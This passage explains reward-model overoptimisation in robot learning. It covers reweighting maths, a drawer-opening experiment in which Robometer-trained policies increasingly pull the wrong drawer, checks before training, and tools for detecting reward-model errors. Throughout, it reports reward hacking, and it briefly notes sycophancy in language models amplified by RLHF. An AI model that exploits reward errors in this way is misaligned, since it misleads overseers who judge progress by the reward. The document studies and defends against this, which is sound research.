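The largest ratio can also be too pessimistic, because one rarely visited state is enough to make it enormous. Another bound uses the average ratio over the states that the new policy visits:

$$\sum_{s,a} d_\pi\,|e| \;\le\; \sqrt{C \times \sum_{s,a} d_D\,e^2}, \qquad C = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi\,\frac{d_\pi}{d_D}$$

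If a policy spends 1% of its time in states that make up a millionth of the data, and otherwise behaves as in the data, the largest ratio is 10,000. For the same reward model, this gives a bound of 10, which is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The average ratio is about 101, which gives a bound of 0.32.

These are upper limits, and one might hope that a cleverer training method could do well without coverage. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that none can in general. They study language models choosing an answer to a prompt, but the argument does not depend on text. Suppose a method knows only the starting policy and a reward model with mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on that policy's behaviour. Then there are cases in which it falls short of some better policy by at least

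$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $C$ is now the average ratio between the better policy and the starting policy. With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.04$, the shortfall is 0.1.

*Correlated Proxies* derives a related guarantee from the correlation $\kappa$ between predicted and true reward on the starting policy's behaviour:

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\text{predicted gain} - \sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)(C-1)}\right)$$

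Each gain is measured in standard deviations of its own reward under the starting policy, and $C$ compares the new policy with the starting one. If the correlation is 0.8 and the predicted gain is 2, the true gain is at least 1 when $C = 5$. When $C = 17$, the lower limit falls to −0.5, so the robot could have got worse despite the same predicted gain.

Small changes in action can raise the ratio a lot. *Correlated Proxies* describes a policy for simulated diabetes treatment that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the starting policy but drove glucose far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a robot arm that drifts an extra millimetre per step ends up 20 cm off course after 200 steps.

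None of these bounds implies that a policy will go where the errors are. A robot could change its behaviour completely and still visit only states that the model scores correctly. That is unlikely if the robot is training on the model's predictions, because training pushes it towards states that the model scores too highly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of language-model training, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) similarly argue that the error to worry about is the one at the optimum, not the average error. With a KL penalty, it is possible to calculate where the optimum lies.

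### Reweighting the starting policy's rollouts

Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability of rollout $\tau$ under the starting policy, $\hat R(\tau)$ its predicted reward, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,\hat R(\tau) \;-\; \lambda \sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,\ln\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

where the second sum is the KL divergence of the new policy from the starting one. To find the maximum, define a new distribution

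$$q(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{\hat R(\tau)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $\hat R$ and substituting it into the objective leaves

$$\lambda \ln Z \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $q$, which multiplies the probability of each rollout by $e^{\hat R/\lambda}$ and rescales the results.

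Say a starting policy succeeds in 20% of rollouts, does the wrong thing convincingly in 15%, and fails in some other way in 65%. The reward model gives 0.6 to successes and to the convincing wrong behaviour, and 0.2 to the other failures. With $1/\lambda = 2$, the first two groups get a weight of $e^{1.2} \approx 3.32$ and the third gets $e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$:

$$Z = 0.20 \times 3.32 + 0.15 \times 3.32 + 0.65 \times 1.49 \approx 2.13$$

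Dividing each term by $Z$ gives 31.1% successes, 23.4% wrong behaviour and 45.5% other failures. The share of wrong behaviour has grown by more than half, although the model never scored it above a success. Scoring above the other failures was enough, because they made up most of the rollouts. A team that looked only at the success rate would see a clear improvement. Luo and colleagues measured this pattern in a robot opening drawers.

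Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the same reweighting to explain why language models come to agree with users' false beliefs. They give an exact formula for the change in any behaviour's share. If the behaviour starts with share $p$, and the average weight $e^{\hat R/\lambda}$ is $M_1$ among rollouts that show it and $M_0$ among the rest, then

$$\text{change in share} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(M_1 - M_0)}{Z}$$

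For the wrong behaviour above, this is $0.15 \times 0.85 \times (3.32 - 1.92)/2.13 \approx 0.084$. If the starting policy never shows a behaviour, $p = 0$ and reweighting cannot produce it.

### Weak and strong optimisation

When the penalty is strong, and optimisation therefore weak, $e^{\hat R/\lambda}$ is close to $1 + \hat R/\lambda$. The share of a class of rollouts $c$ then changes from $p_0(c)$ to approximately

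$$p(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar R_c - \bar R}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $\bar R_c$ is the average predicted reward in the class and $\bar R$ is the average over all rollouts. Only averages matter here. In the example $\bar R$ is 0.34, so the wrong behaviour is 0.26 above average, and with $1/\lambda = 0.1$ its share grows from 15% to 15.4%.

As optimisation becomes stronger, the spread of scores within a class starts to matter. In a modified version of the example, the wrong behaviour scores 0.5 in 14% of all rollouts and 0.95 in another 1%, perhaps because a certain camera view makes it look perfect. Its average score is 0.53, below the 0.6 for successes. The table shows the optimum as optimisation strength increases.

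| $1/\lambda$ | Successes | Wrong behaviour | Other failures | Average predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting policy) | 20% | 15% | 65% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 32% | 21% | 47% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 46% | 33% | 20% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 34% | 64% | 2% | 0.78 |
| 20 | 2% | 98% | under 0.1% | 0.94 |

At first, successes and wrong behaviour both replace the low-scoring failures. Later, the 1% of rollouts that score 0.95 replace everything else, and the success rate collapses while the predicted reward keeps rising. Comparing class averages beforehand would not have revealed the coming collapse. Shapira and colleagues show that rare, very high scores can reverse the direction of change in the same way. In the original example, where both groups always scored 0.6, even the strongest optimisation would have settled at 57% successes and 43% wrong behaviour.

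Something similar happens without a penalty when a system generates $N$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, a method called best-of-N. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that language models over-optimise with this method as well as with reinforcement learning. A robot can't run ten real rollouts and keep the best, because each one changes the scene, but it can choose between candidate motions before moving. If a fraction $U$ of candidates score no higher than a given one, and ties are negligible, best-of-N multiplies that candidate's probability by

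$$N\,U^{N-1}$$

Choosing the highest-scoring of $N = 10$ samples makes a candidate at the 99th percentile about nine times as likely as before selection. With $N = 100$ it becomes 37 times as likely, while one at the 95th percentile becomes less likely than before. Unlike exponential reweighting, best-of-$N$ selection depends only on how the scores rank, so a candidate gains nothing from scoring far above the others instead of just above them.

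Choosing the highest-scoring of $N$ candidates can make no candidate more than $N$ times as likely, which limits the coverage ratio to $N$. Huang and colleagues prove that the possible loss from errors in the reward model grows in proportion to $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. Drawing more candidates raises the chance that at least one is good, but past some point the loss from these errors outweighs that benefit.

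The KL penalty also limits the coverage ratio. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that, for rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the optimum never makes an outcome more than $e^{R_{\max}/\lambda}$ times as likely. For a maximum reward of 1, this bound is 7.4 when $1/\lambda = 2$, which is useful if the scored data came from the starting policy. When $1/\lambda = 20$, it is 485 million, which is too large to be a useful limit in practice.

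### How real training departs from the formula

The derivation assumes that a policy can produce any mix of rollouts. A real robot can't choose where the blocks start or whether an object slips, so it can't make lucky rollouts more common. It may also be able to make some rollouts more common only by making certain others less common. Luo and colleagues therefore compare a failure's reward with the rewards of the rollouts it would replace. For example, if a policy always stacks one of two cubes, stacking the wrong cube must score higher than stacking the right one to become more common, not just higher than the average of all rollouts.

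Most training also stops before it reaches the optimum. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), improves the policy in many small updates. Shapira and colleagues expect it to approximate the exponential formula only when training runs close to convergence and the network is flexible enough. A team training a robot with a fixed number of rollouts may get much less reweighting than the penalty would allow.

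In other ways, training can go further than the formula, which only makes existing behaviour more or less frequent by reweighting it. Updating a whole network can create behaviour that the starting policy never showed, so Luo and colleagues treat the formula as a first approximation.

How far a policy can move also depends on what the penalty compares it with. PPO limits each update relative to the policy just before it. As Liu and colleagues explain, language-model training commonly adds a KL penalty relative to the original policy, but a robot team may leave that out. Return to the rail, where the reward model predicts $x/60$ at position $x$ and the true reward peaks at 60 cm. Suppose the gripper's stopping points are spread around 60 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Reweighting with $1/\lambda = 30$ multiplies the probability of stopping at $x$ by $e^{x/2}$, which moves the centre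 of a normal distribution by

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^2 = 2 \text{ cm}$$

and leaves its spread unchanged. If the penalty always refers to the starting policy, the gripper settles around 62 cm and loses about 3% of the true reward. If each round measures the penalty from the previous round's policy, the centre moves another 2 cm every time. After 20 rounds it reaches the end of the rail.

In offline training like DeepMind's, this kind of gradual drift can't happen on the robot itself. Selection happens on a computer, using estimated returns that contain their own errors as well as the reward model's. The team may not see the resulting behaviour until it runs the finished policy on the arm.

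## A drawer experiment in which success and error rise together

Reweighting by predicted reward can make a wrong behaviour more common even as the success rate improves. In October 2026, Luo and colleagues showed this with a simulated robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, then tested the trained policies on a physical arm.

### The task and the control

The middle drawer starts closed, and the upper drawer starts almost halfway out. Each rollout falls into one of three classes:

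- In a *success*, the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open.
- In a *wrong-object failure*, the middle drawer does not end that far open, and the arm at some point pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.
- Every other rollout is an *other failure*.

The simulator tracks the positions of the drawers, so this sorting doesn't depend on the reward model.

The arm runs a *diffusion policy*, a network that generates a short series of movements by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. The starting policy had learned only by imitating demonstrations, so no reward model had influenced it. The team tried it on twelve cabinet layouts and chose one where it succeeded in three of eight attempts, which left room for both improvement and error. They then ran every policy on the same 512 random seeds, so all faced the same conditions. The starting policy succeeded in 88 rollouts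 (17%), pulled the wrong drawer in 72 (14%) and failed in some other way in 352 (69%).

Training used PPO and updated all 252 million parameters of the network's denoising part. Each run lasted 40 iterations of 126 rollouts, and each rollout received a single reward at its end. In five runs this reward came from Robometer, the general-purpose reward model trained on progress labels and comparisons between videos. Robometer was given eight frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and its estimated probability of success was the reward. Robometer's parameters stayed fixed.

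Five control runs used the same starting policy, algorithm and number of rollouts, but the simulator computed the reward as the final opening of the middle drawer divided by 54 mm, capped at 1. Touching the upper drawer earned neither a reward nor a penalty.

### Both rates rise under Robometer

Under Robometer, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures rose by 10.9. Under the control, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to 5.2. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points across the five Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to 4.1 points across the five control runs, so the two ranges don't overlap. Three more runs with each reward, on a second machine, gave similar results.

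Over all eight Robometer runs, about half of the gain in success came from rollouts in which the arm opened the middle drawer but also pulled the upper one further out. Successes in which the arm left the upper drawer alone rose by 4.8 points under Robometer and by 10.8 under the control.

The Robometer policies' average KL divergence from the starting policy was 2.46 per decision, against 2.33 for the control, so the result isn't simply due to their having moved further from where they started. The choice of 20 mm as the threshold doesn't explain it either, because the difference between the two rewards persisted at every threshold from 5 to 50 mm.

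The team repeated the experiment on another layout, from a second starting policy that had already trained on rewards from RoboReward and Robometer. Success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Every policy faced the same seeds, so individual cases can be followed. Across the five runs, 302 rollouts that had failed in other ways became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 went from success to the wrong drawer, and 50 went the opposite way. Training mostly turned aimless failures into purposeful movement, some of it toward the wrong drawer.

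Stronger optimisation can also make the success rate fall. In a separate set of experiments, training left the diffusion network fixed and learned only which of 24 noise sequences to start it from. Such a selector can concentrate on a few sequences with very high scores. In one drawer run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 rollouts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. The full set covered 29 drawer and stacking settings and included LIV, an older reward model that compares the last image with the instruction. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 29 settings, so a learned visual reward doesn't always have this effect.

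### The action without the object

Robometer had been trained on videos paired with the instructions of other tasks, and it had produced no false positives when its own team trained an arm to move a bowl, so one would expect it to detect the wrong drawer. To find out how much it used the instruction, Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 recorded drawer rollouts with different instructions.

With the instruction "pick up the cup", the average score fell to between 0.01 and 0.02 in every class, so Robometer does respond to the kind of task described. With "open the top drawer", the average for rollouts in which the arm had opened the middle drawer rose from 0.68 to 0.75, when it should have fallen. The average for wrong-object failures went from 0.62 to 0.60. Robometer apparently detects that a drawer is opening but hardly uses the words that specify which one. Instructions borrowed from other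 tasks probably did little to teach this distinction, because most of them differ in much more than the object's position. The team suggests training on videos of the same action performed on different objects.

RoboReward-8B, which Lee and colleagues trained to give ratings from 1 to 5, has the same weakness. For the task "open the top drawer", its average rating was 4.91 for rollouts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 for those that opened the top one. Three policies trained on its ratings all pulled the wrong drawer more often.

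The rule published in *Robometer* doesn't avoid the problem. It penalises each step before a declared success, and its threshold for success is a predicted probability of 0.6. In 4,464 rollouts from the experiments with noise sequences, it would have declared success in 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of real successes. It would also have done so earlier for the wrong drawer, at step 236 on average compared with 295 for the correct one, sparing the policy about 60 steps of penalties. Perhaps the upper drawer's head start makes it look finished sooner.

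The table compares the four rewards, all from the first starting policy. Changes are in percentage points.

| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening measured by the simulator | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, probability of success at the end | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, its developers' rule | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |

The fault here lies in learned visual judgement. The study does not trace it to mistakes by individual people, and both models learned mostly from software-generated labels. Someone who confused the drawers while scoring could cause the same error in a reward model, but this experiment does not show how often that happens.

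### On a physical arm

The team built a cabinet to match the simulated one and ran the policies on a Franka Research 3 arm without further training. In each of 120 rounds, the starting policy, a policy trained on Robometer and a policy trained on the control made one attempt each, in random order. The trained policies came from three training runs per reward.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
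|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the control | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Before the first trial, the team chose its main comparison, the rate of wrong-object failures under Robometer minus the rate under the control. The difference was 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0. Each of the three Robometer policies pulled the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 of its 40 attempts, and each control policy did so in 3 to 5. The increase in success under Robometer is less certain, because its interval includes zero. An earlier trial with the second starting policy, at 40 attempts per policy, also found more wrong-object failures under Robometer but was too small to be conclusive.

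Robometer scored the real videos less accurately than the simulated ones. On the starting policy's attempts, it gave wrong-object failures an average of 0.59 and successes only 0.34. The fault is therefore unlikely to come from the artificial look of simulated images. But all the training was in simulation, so the experiment doesn't show how fast the error would grow if a physical arm learned directly from Robometer. The experiment also covers only the drawer task.

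### Why an accuracy of 0.85 is no protection

A common test of a reward model is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. On the 512 rollouts of the first starting policy, Robometer reached 0.850, which looks good enough to train on.

The 0.850 mixes two very different comparisons. A randomly chosen failure is either a wrong-object failure ($W$) or an other failure ($N$). If $\lambda$ is the fraction of failures that involve the wrong object, the overall figure for successes ($S$) against all failures ($F$) is exactly

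$$A_{S,F} = \lambda\,A_{S,W} + (1-\lambda)\,A_{S,N}$$

The starting policy failed 424 times, and 72 of these failures involved the wrong drawer, so $\lambda = 72/424 \approx 0.17$. Robometer told successes from other failures with an AUROC of 0.914, but from wrong-object failures with only 0.539, which is hardly better than guessing:

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.09 + 0.76 = 0.85$$

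Nearly all of the overall figure comes from the second term. If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the first term would have been zero and the overall figure would still have been 0.76. The rarer a failure is in the test data, the less it can lower the overall figure.

Repeating the test after training would barely have helped. By then, wrong-object failures made up about a third of all failures. If both component AUROCs had stayed the same, the overall AUROC would have dropped only to about 0.79, even though the arm was pulling the wrong drawer in a quarter of its rollouts.

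In the experiments with the second starting policy, Robometer tended to score rollouts that opened the wrong drawer higher than successes. Its AUROC for successes against these wrong-object failures was 0.372, but its overall AUROC was 0.813 because it separated successes from other failures almost perfectly (0.959). Thirteen of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts were wrong-object failures. The top scores matter most under strong optimisation, which explains why the selectors with 24 noise sequences could lose successes.

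Lee and colleagues had found that better accuracy on held-out rollouts went with better policies. The two findings are compatible because average accuracy can distinguish a poor reward model from a decent one without revealing a confusion that affects one kind of failure.

### A check before training

A more useful comparison follows from the reweighting rule, which under weak optimisation depends only on average predicted rewards. Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that needs no policy training:

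1. Run the starting policy many times.
2. Sort the rollouts into successes and named kinds of failure, using measurements that don't come from the reward model.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of each kind of failure with the average over all rollouts. Expect any kind that lies above it to become more common.

For the first starting policy, wrong-object failures scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.32 across all rollouts. The check therefore predicts that these failures will increase, even though successes score slightly higher than they do.

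The check indicates the direction of a change more reliably than its size. To estimate the size, the team reweighted the starting policy's rollouts until their average reward had risen as much as it did in training, which requires knowing how training turned out. For the eight Robometer runs from the first starting policy, this method estimated a 7.2-point rise in wrong-object failures, while the measured rise was 10.2 points. For Robometer runs from the second starting policy, it estimated a 4.1-point rise in success, while the measured rise was 8.4 points. Reweighting doesn't account for any new movements the policy learns during training.

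### Predictions about stacking

The team next tested the rule by using it to make predictions about a task before any training. The arm's instruction is to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A second cube, the decoy, is either blue or almost the same red. The policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy.

As a result, the policy chose mostly by position. In one scene with the near-red decoy, it used the cube in the first of two positions for 74% of its stacks, and for 78% after the team swapped the cubes. Robometer's scores also depended on position, and were higher for stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was. With the near-red decoy, this effect was larger than the score difference between the right cube and the wrong one.

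The team predicted that wrong stacks would increase if the near-red decoy was always in the second position. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of rollouts, averaged over three runs. When the simulator rewarded correct stacks instead, wrong stacks disappeared.

With the cubes swapped, the position that earned more reward now held the correct cube, and the team predicted no increase in wrong stacks. The share of wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. Robometer was no better at telling the cubes apart, but its error now happened to reward the correct choice. If the team had tested only this arrangement, it would have found nothing wrong with the reward.

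In the third test, the decoy was again in the second position, but it was blue in half of the rollouts and nearly red in the rest. The policy chose by position, so it could hardly learn a separate habit for each colour. Averaged over both colours, the first position earned more because Robometer gave blue stacks low scores. The team therefore predicted that the correct cube's share of stacks would rise with both decoys. It did, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. Applying the rule to each colour separately would instead have predicted a growing share for the nearly red decoy. To use the rule here, the team had to know which situations the policy could tell apart, which is harder to establish than an average score.

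### Putting the other objects back

If Robometer can't tell which drawer moved, one remedy is to show it images in which only the correct drawer can move. After each rollout, the team restored the simulator to the moment of each of the eight frames, returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, and rendered the images again. The unchanged Robometer then scored the new images to produce a *re-rendered reward*. The arm and the middle drawer look the same as in the original frames, but if the rollout pulled the upper drawer, the new images show an arm moving in front of a cabinet where nothing has opened.

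On the first starting policy's rollouts, the average score of wrong-object failures dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The average score of successes hardly changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. In three policies trained on the new images, the success rate rose by 14.1 points and the rate of wrong-object failures changed by 1.9 points, with an interval that includes zero. These results are practically the same as those from training on the simulator's own measurement. On the physical arm, these policies pulled the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 attempts, against 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies, with about the same success rate.

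In stacking, with the near-red decoy in the second position, the starting policy made 24 correct stacks and 26 wrong ones in 128 rollouts. The three policies trained on re-rendered images each made 102 to 106 correct stacks and no wrong ones.

Several simpler alternatives failed, including rendering the images again without moving the objects back. This left 47 to 91 wrong stacks in 128 rollouts and increased wrong-drawer failures from 72 to 133 of 512. The improvement therefore came from resetting the objects, not from rendering the images twice.

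The team also tried a rule that kept Robometer's score only if no unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, and gave zero otherwise. Wrong-object failures fell from 72 to 29, but successes fell from 88 to 25. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the arm had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm, so the rule withheld the reward from almost all successful attempts.

Contrasting two instructions doesn't work either. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" is meant to isolate the part that depends on the drawer. But Robometer responds to these instructions the wrong way round, so the difference was higher for a success than for a wrong-object failure only 19% of the time.

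The team trained a small success classifier for the drawer task on 384 rollouts labelled by the simulator, including some from policies that had already optimised a learned reward. From the second starting policy, six runs that used the classifier as their only reward raised success by 15.8 points, with no increase in wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave a gain of 15.5 points, so the general-purpose model added nothing measurable. The classifier requires the task-specific labelling that general-purpose models are supposed to replace, although people could feasibly provide 384 labels.

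Re-rendering needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore any moment of a rollout and move objects separately. A team training directly on a physical robot has only the recorded video. It could edit the other drawer out of the images, but Luo and colleagues did not test this, and an editing error would give the policy something new to exploit.

### The check's record

The table lists nine of the team's simulated studies with the check's prediction and the change in wrong-object failures, in percentage points.

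| Task and reward | Average score, wrong-object / all rollouts | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, first start, Robometer | 0.61 / 0.32 | rise | +10.9 |
| Drawer, second start, Robometer | 0.70 / 0.34 | rise | +3.8 |
| Drawer, second start, success classifier | 0.05 / 0.12 | no rise | −1.2 |
| Drawer, first start, Robometer's published rule | 0.70 / 0.63 | rise | +11.1 |
| Drawer, first start, re-rendered | 0.19 / 0.27 | no rise | +1.9 |
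| Stacking, near-red decoy in higher-scoring position | by position | rise | +48.4 |
| Stacking, cubes swapped | by position | no rise | −18.0 |
| Stacking, blue or near-red decoy | by position | no rise | −18 |
| Stacking, near-red decoy, re-rendered | 0.01 / at least 0.10 | no rise | −20 |

The predicted direction is right in all nine studies, counting +1.9 as no detectable rise. The team reports that it made six of the predictions (those for stacking, Robometer's published rule and the re-rendered drawer images) before training. This is a strong record for such a simple comparison, but one team ran all nine studies, they cover only two tasks, and most of them concern the same reward model.

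The check also seems practical on a real robot. Only ten of the starting policy's 120 physical attempts were wrong-object failures, but they were enough to detect a gap. Their average score was 0.50 above the overall average, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.67. Detecting a smaller gap would take more attempts.

The second step is harder, because someone has to name the kinds of failure in advance. Luo and colleagues knew that the robot might go for the upper drawer or the decoy cube instead, because they had put them there. If nobody thinks to measure spilled food or a scratched table, rollouts with those failures are counted among the successes or the other failures, and the check misses them. The check also can't cover a failure that the starting policy never produces, because there is no average score to compare.

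A team can at least anticipate that a robot will sometimes confuse one object with another. *InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark for following instructions, examined 18 cases in which the robot policy π0.5 failed to reach the right object. In 15 of them, it picked up something that shared a feature with the target, such as a yellow lotion bottle when the instruction asked for a yellow lemon. The benchmark involved no training against a reward model, but it shows that a widely used kind of starting policy already makes the mistake that a reward like Robometer's could reinforce.

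## Detecting exploitation of the reward model

A team can look for exploitable errors in the reward model before training any policy, while training a trial policy, or while training the real one. The earlier tests need fewer resources, but they rely on behaviour that the robot may abandon once it starts to optimise the reward.

### Accuracy on held-out scores

The easiest test is to hold out some human judgements and count how often the reward model matches them. This takes no robot time, but it doesn't cover behaviour outside the test data, which is how the reward models of Tien and colleagues could be more than 90% accurate and still produce bad policies.

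Errors in the test labels blur the result further. If people pick the wrong rollout in a random fraction $p$ of comparisons, and the model is right in a fraction $a$, the two agree in a fraction

$$a(1-p) + (1-a)p = p + (1-2p)\,a$$

With 20% label errors, even a perfect model measures only 80%, and a 10-point difference between two models shrinks to 6 points.

Label errors can also make one task look harder than another. On the RoboArena rollouts, the best accuracy Tian and colleagues measured was 0.77 for picking and placing and 0.62 for using tools. A single evaluator scored each rollout. If evaluators got 5% of the picking pairs and 25% of the tool pairs wrong (these rates are guesses), the formula gives true accuracies of 0.80 and 0.74, so label errors would account for more than half of the measured gap.

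Taking the majority of three judgements would cut a random error rate of 15% to about 6%, but it would require three times as many judgements. It would not correct a mistake that all three people make.

### Accuracy by type of failure

Overall accuracy mostly reflects the most common failures. Robometer scored 0.85 on the drawer task, but its accuracy was close to chance on failures involving the wrong drawer. Measuring accuracy separately for each kind of failure avoids this problem, but someone has to sort the failures, and each kind needs enough examples. A model that wrongly accepts one in ten failures of a given kind still has a 4% chance of rejecting every one in a test with 30 examples.

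*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* includes a benchmark of this type, with 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies on 52 tasks. Its test cases cover motion without a result (such as wiping that leaves the stain), wrong objects or destinations, results that the robot then undoes, and camera views that hide the outcome. Annotators marked the events that advance or set back each task, so the benchmark can test whether predicted progress falls after a setback. The table shows four of the 27 models tested, plus a control that outputs elapsed time without using the video.

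| Model | Correlation with elapsed time in successful videos | Share of real setbacks detected | Share of predicted setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.00 | 0% | – |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.81 | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer 4B | 0.83 | 26% | 18% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 4B | 0.60 | 52% | 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 0.90 | 24% | 74% |

The control beats every model on the common measure in the first column but detects no setbacks. General-purpose vision-language models detected dropped objects far more often than chance, but were barely better than chance when the robot put something in the wrong place. When a camera showed nothing of the task, most models that compared pairs of images still predicted progress, and none of the 27 has an output that means "cannot tell".

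False alarms limit the use of these models as detectors. *FLORA* (2026) tests its reward model on 4,861 human-labelled time steps from 40 recordings of two-armed robots. The model marks about 11% of normal steps as failures. If 2% of steps were failures and the model caught them all, only about one alarm in six would be correct. GPT-6 Astra came closest to FLORA's model at spotting bad actions but detected none of the failures.

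Luo and colleagues propose a check, run before training, that also sorts failures by type but compares each type's average score with that of the rollouts it could replace. The check took 120 to 512 rollouts of the starting policy, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

### Which inputs drive the prediction

Another approach is to find out what the reward model responds to. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, did this with two kinds of map. A *gradient map* shows how much the predicted reward would change if each pixel changed slightly. An *occlusion map* shows how much it changes when each region of the image is blurred in turn. Both need only the model and some recorded images, and a person has to interpret them.

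In one test by Michaud and colleagues, an agent on a small grid had to reach a goal square that appeared in one of two corners. The reward model took an image from before each move and one from after it. The correct rule uses both images, because the agent covers the goal when it arrives. The gradient map showed that the model hardly used the first image. The researchers guessed that it had learned the simpler rule of giving a reward whenever no goal is visible.

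They tested the guess on handmade images. When the goal was removed, the model predicted a reward close to 1. When there were two goals, it predicted about 0 even if the agent had just reached one of them. On ordinary images, its predictions had matched the true reward closely.

The maps do not show whether an error matters for training. A policy trained with this reward model in a world with two goals did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, but the same model would fail badly if the world contained an object that deleted the goals. In the video game Seaquest, the occlusion map showed that a reward model relied on the score display. Its predictions became much noisier when the team removed the display, but a policy trained with the model still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward.

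Michaud and colleagues did not test robots, but their method of using hand-made inputs can be applied to them. Luo and colleagues ran this kind of test when they rescored drawer videos with the instruction changed to "open the top drawer", which required no robot time. The tester still has to guess correctly what the reward model confuses before choosing what to change.

### Distances between reward functions

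In simulation, where the true reward is available, a team can measure how far a reward model is from it. Two reward functions can give very different numbers and still favour the same policies, so subtracting one from the other doesn't work. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which is designed to ignore such differences.

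First, it removes any term of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which has no effect on the best policies. To do this, it replaces each reward function $R$ with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn independently at random. Adding a $\Phi$ term to $R$ changes the expectation by exactly the opposite amount, so $C(R)$ stays the same.

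Second, it samples transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards. Correlation does not depend on scale, so doubling every reward does not change $\rho$.

Third, it turns the correlation into a distance:

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. It takes little compute, and a rough estimate for a simple task took 17 seconds.

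The distance between the true reward and the reward model depends on which transitions are sampled. For the gripper on the 100 cm rail, the true reward peaks at 60 cm, but the reward model's output keeps rising. If every sampled position lies between 0 and 60 cm, the two rewards agree perfectly and the distance is 0. If the sample covers the whole rail evenly, the correlation drops to 0.53 and the distance rises to 0.48.

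Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the same problem in a simulated maze with a reward that equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random movement and 0.00005 on those from an expert policy, so it looked better than the rewards learned from labels or comparisons. Only a mixture of random and expert behaviour revealed the fault, with a distance of 0.397. Policies trained on this reward had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

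There is a guarantee, but it also depends on coverage. The return lost by optimising the wrong reward is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}$$

where $\lVert R\rVert$ is the size of the true reward and $K$ is the largest factor by which an optimal policy for either reward makes some transition more often than it appears in the sample. With $K = 10$, the distance has to be below about 0.006 before the bound falls under $\lVert R\rVert/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the return from collecting a typical reward at every step.

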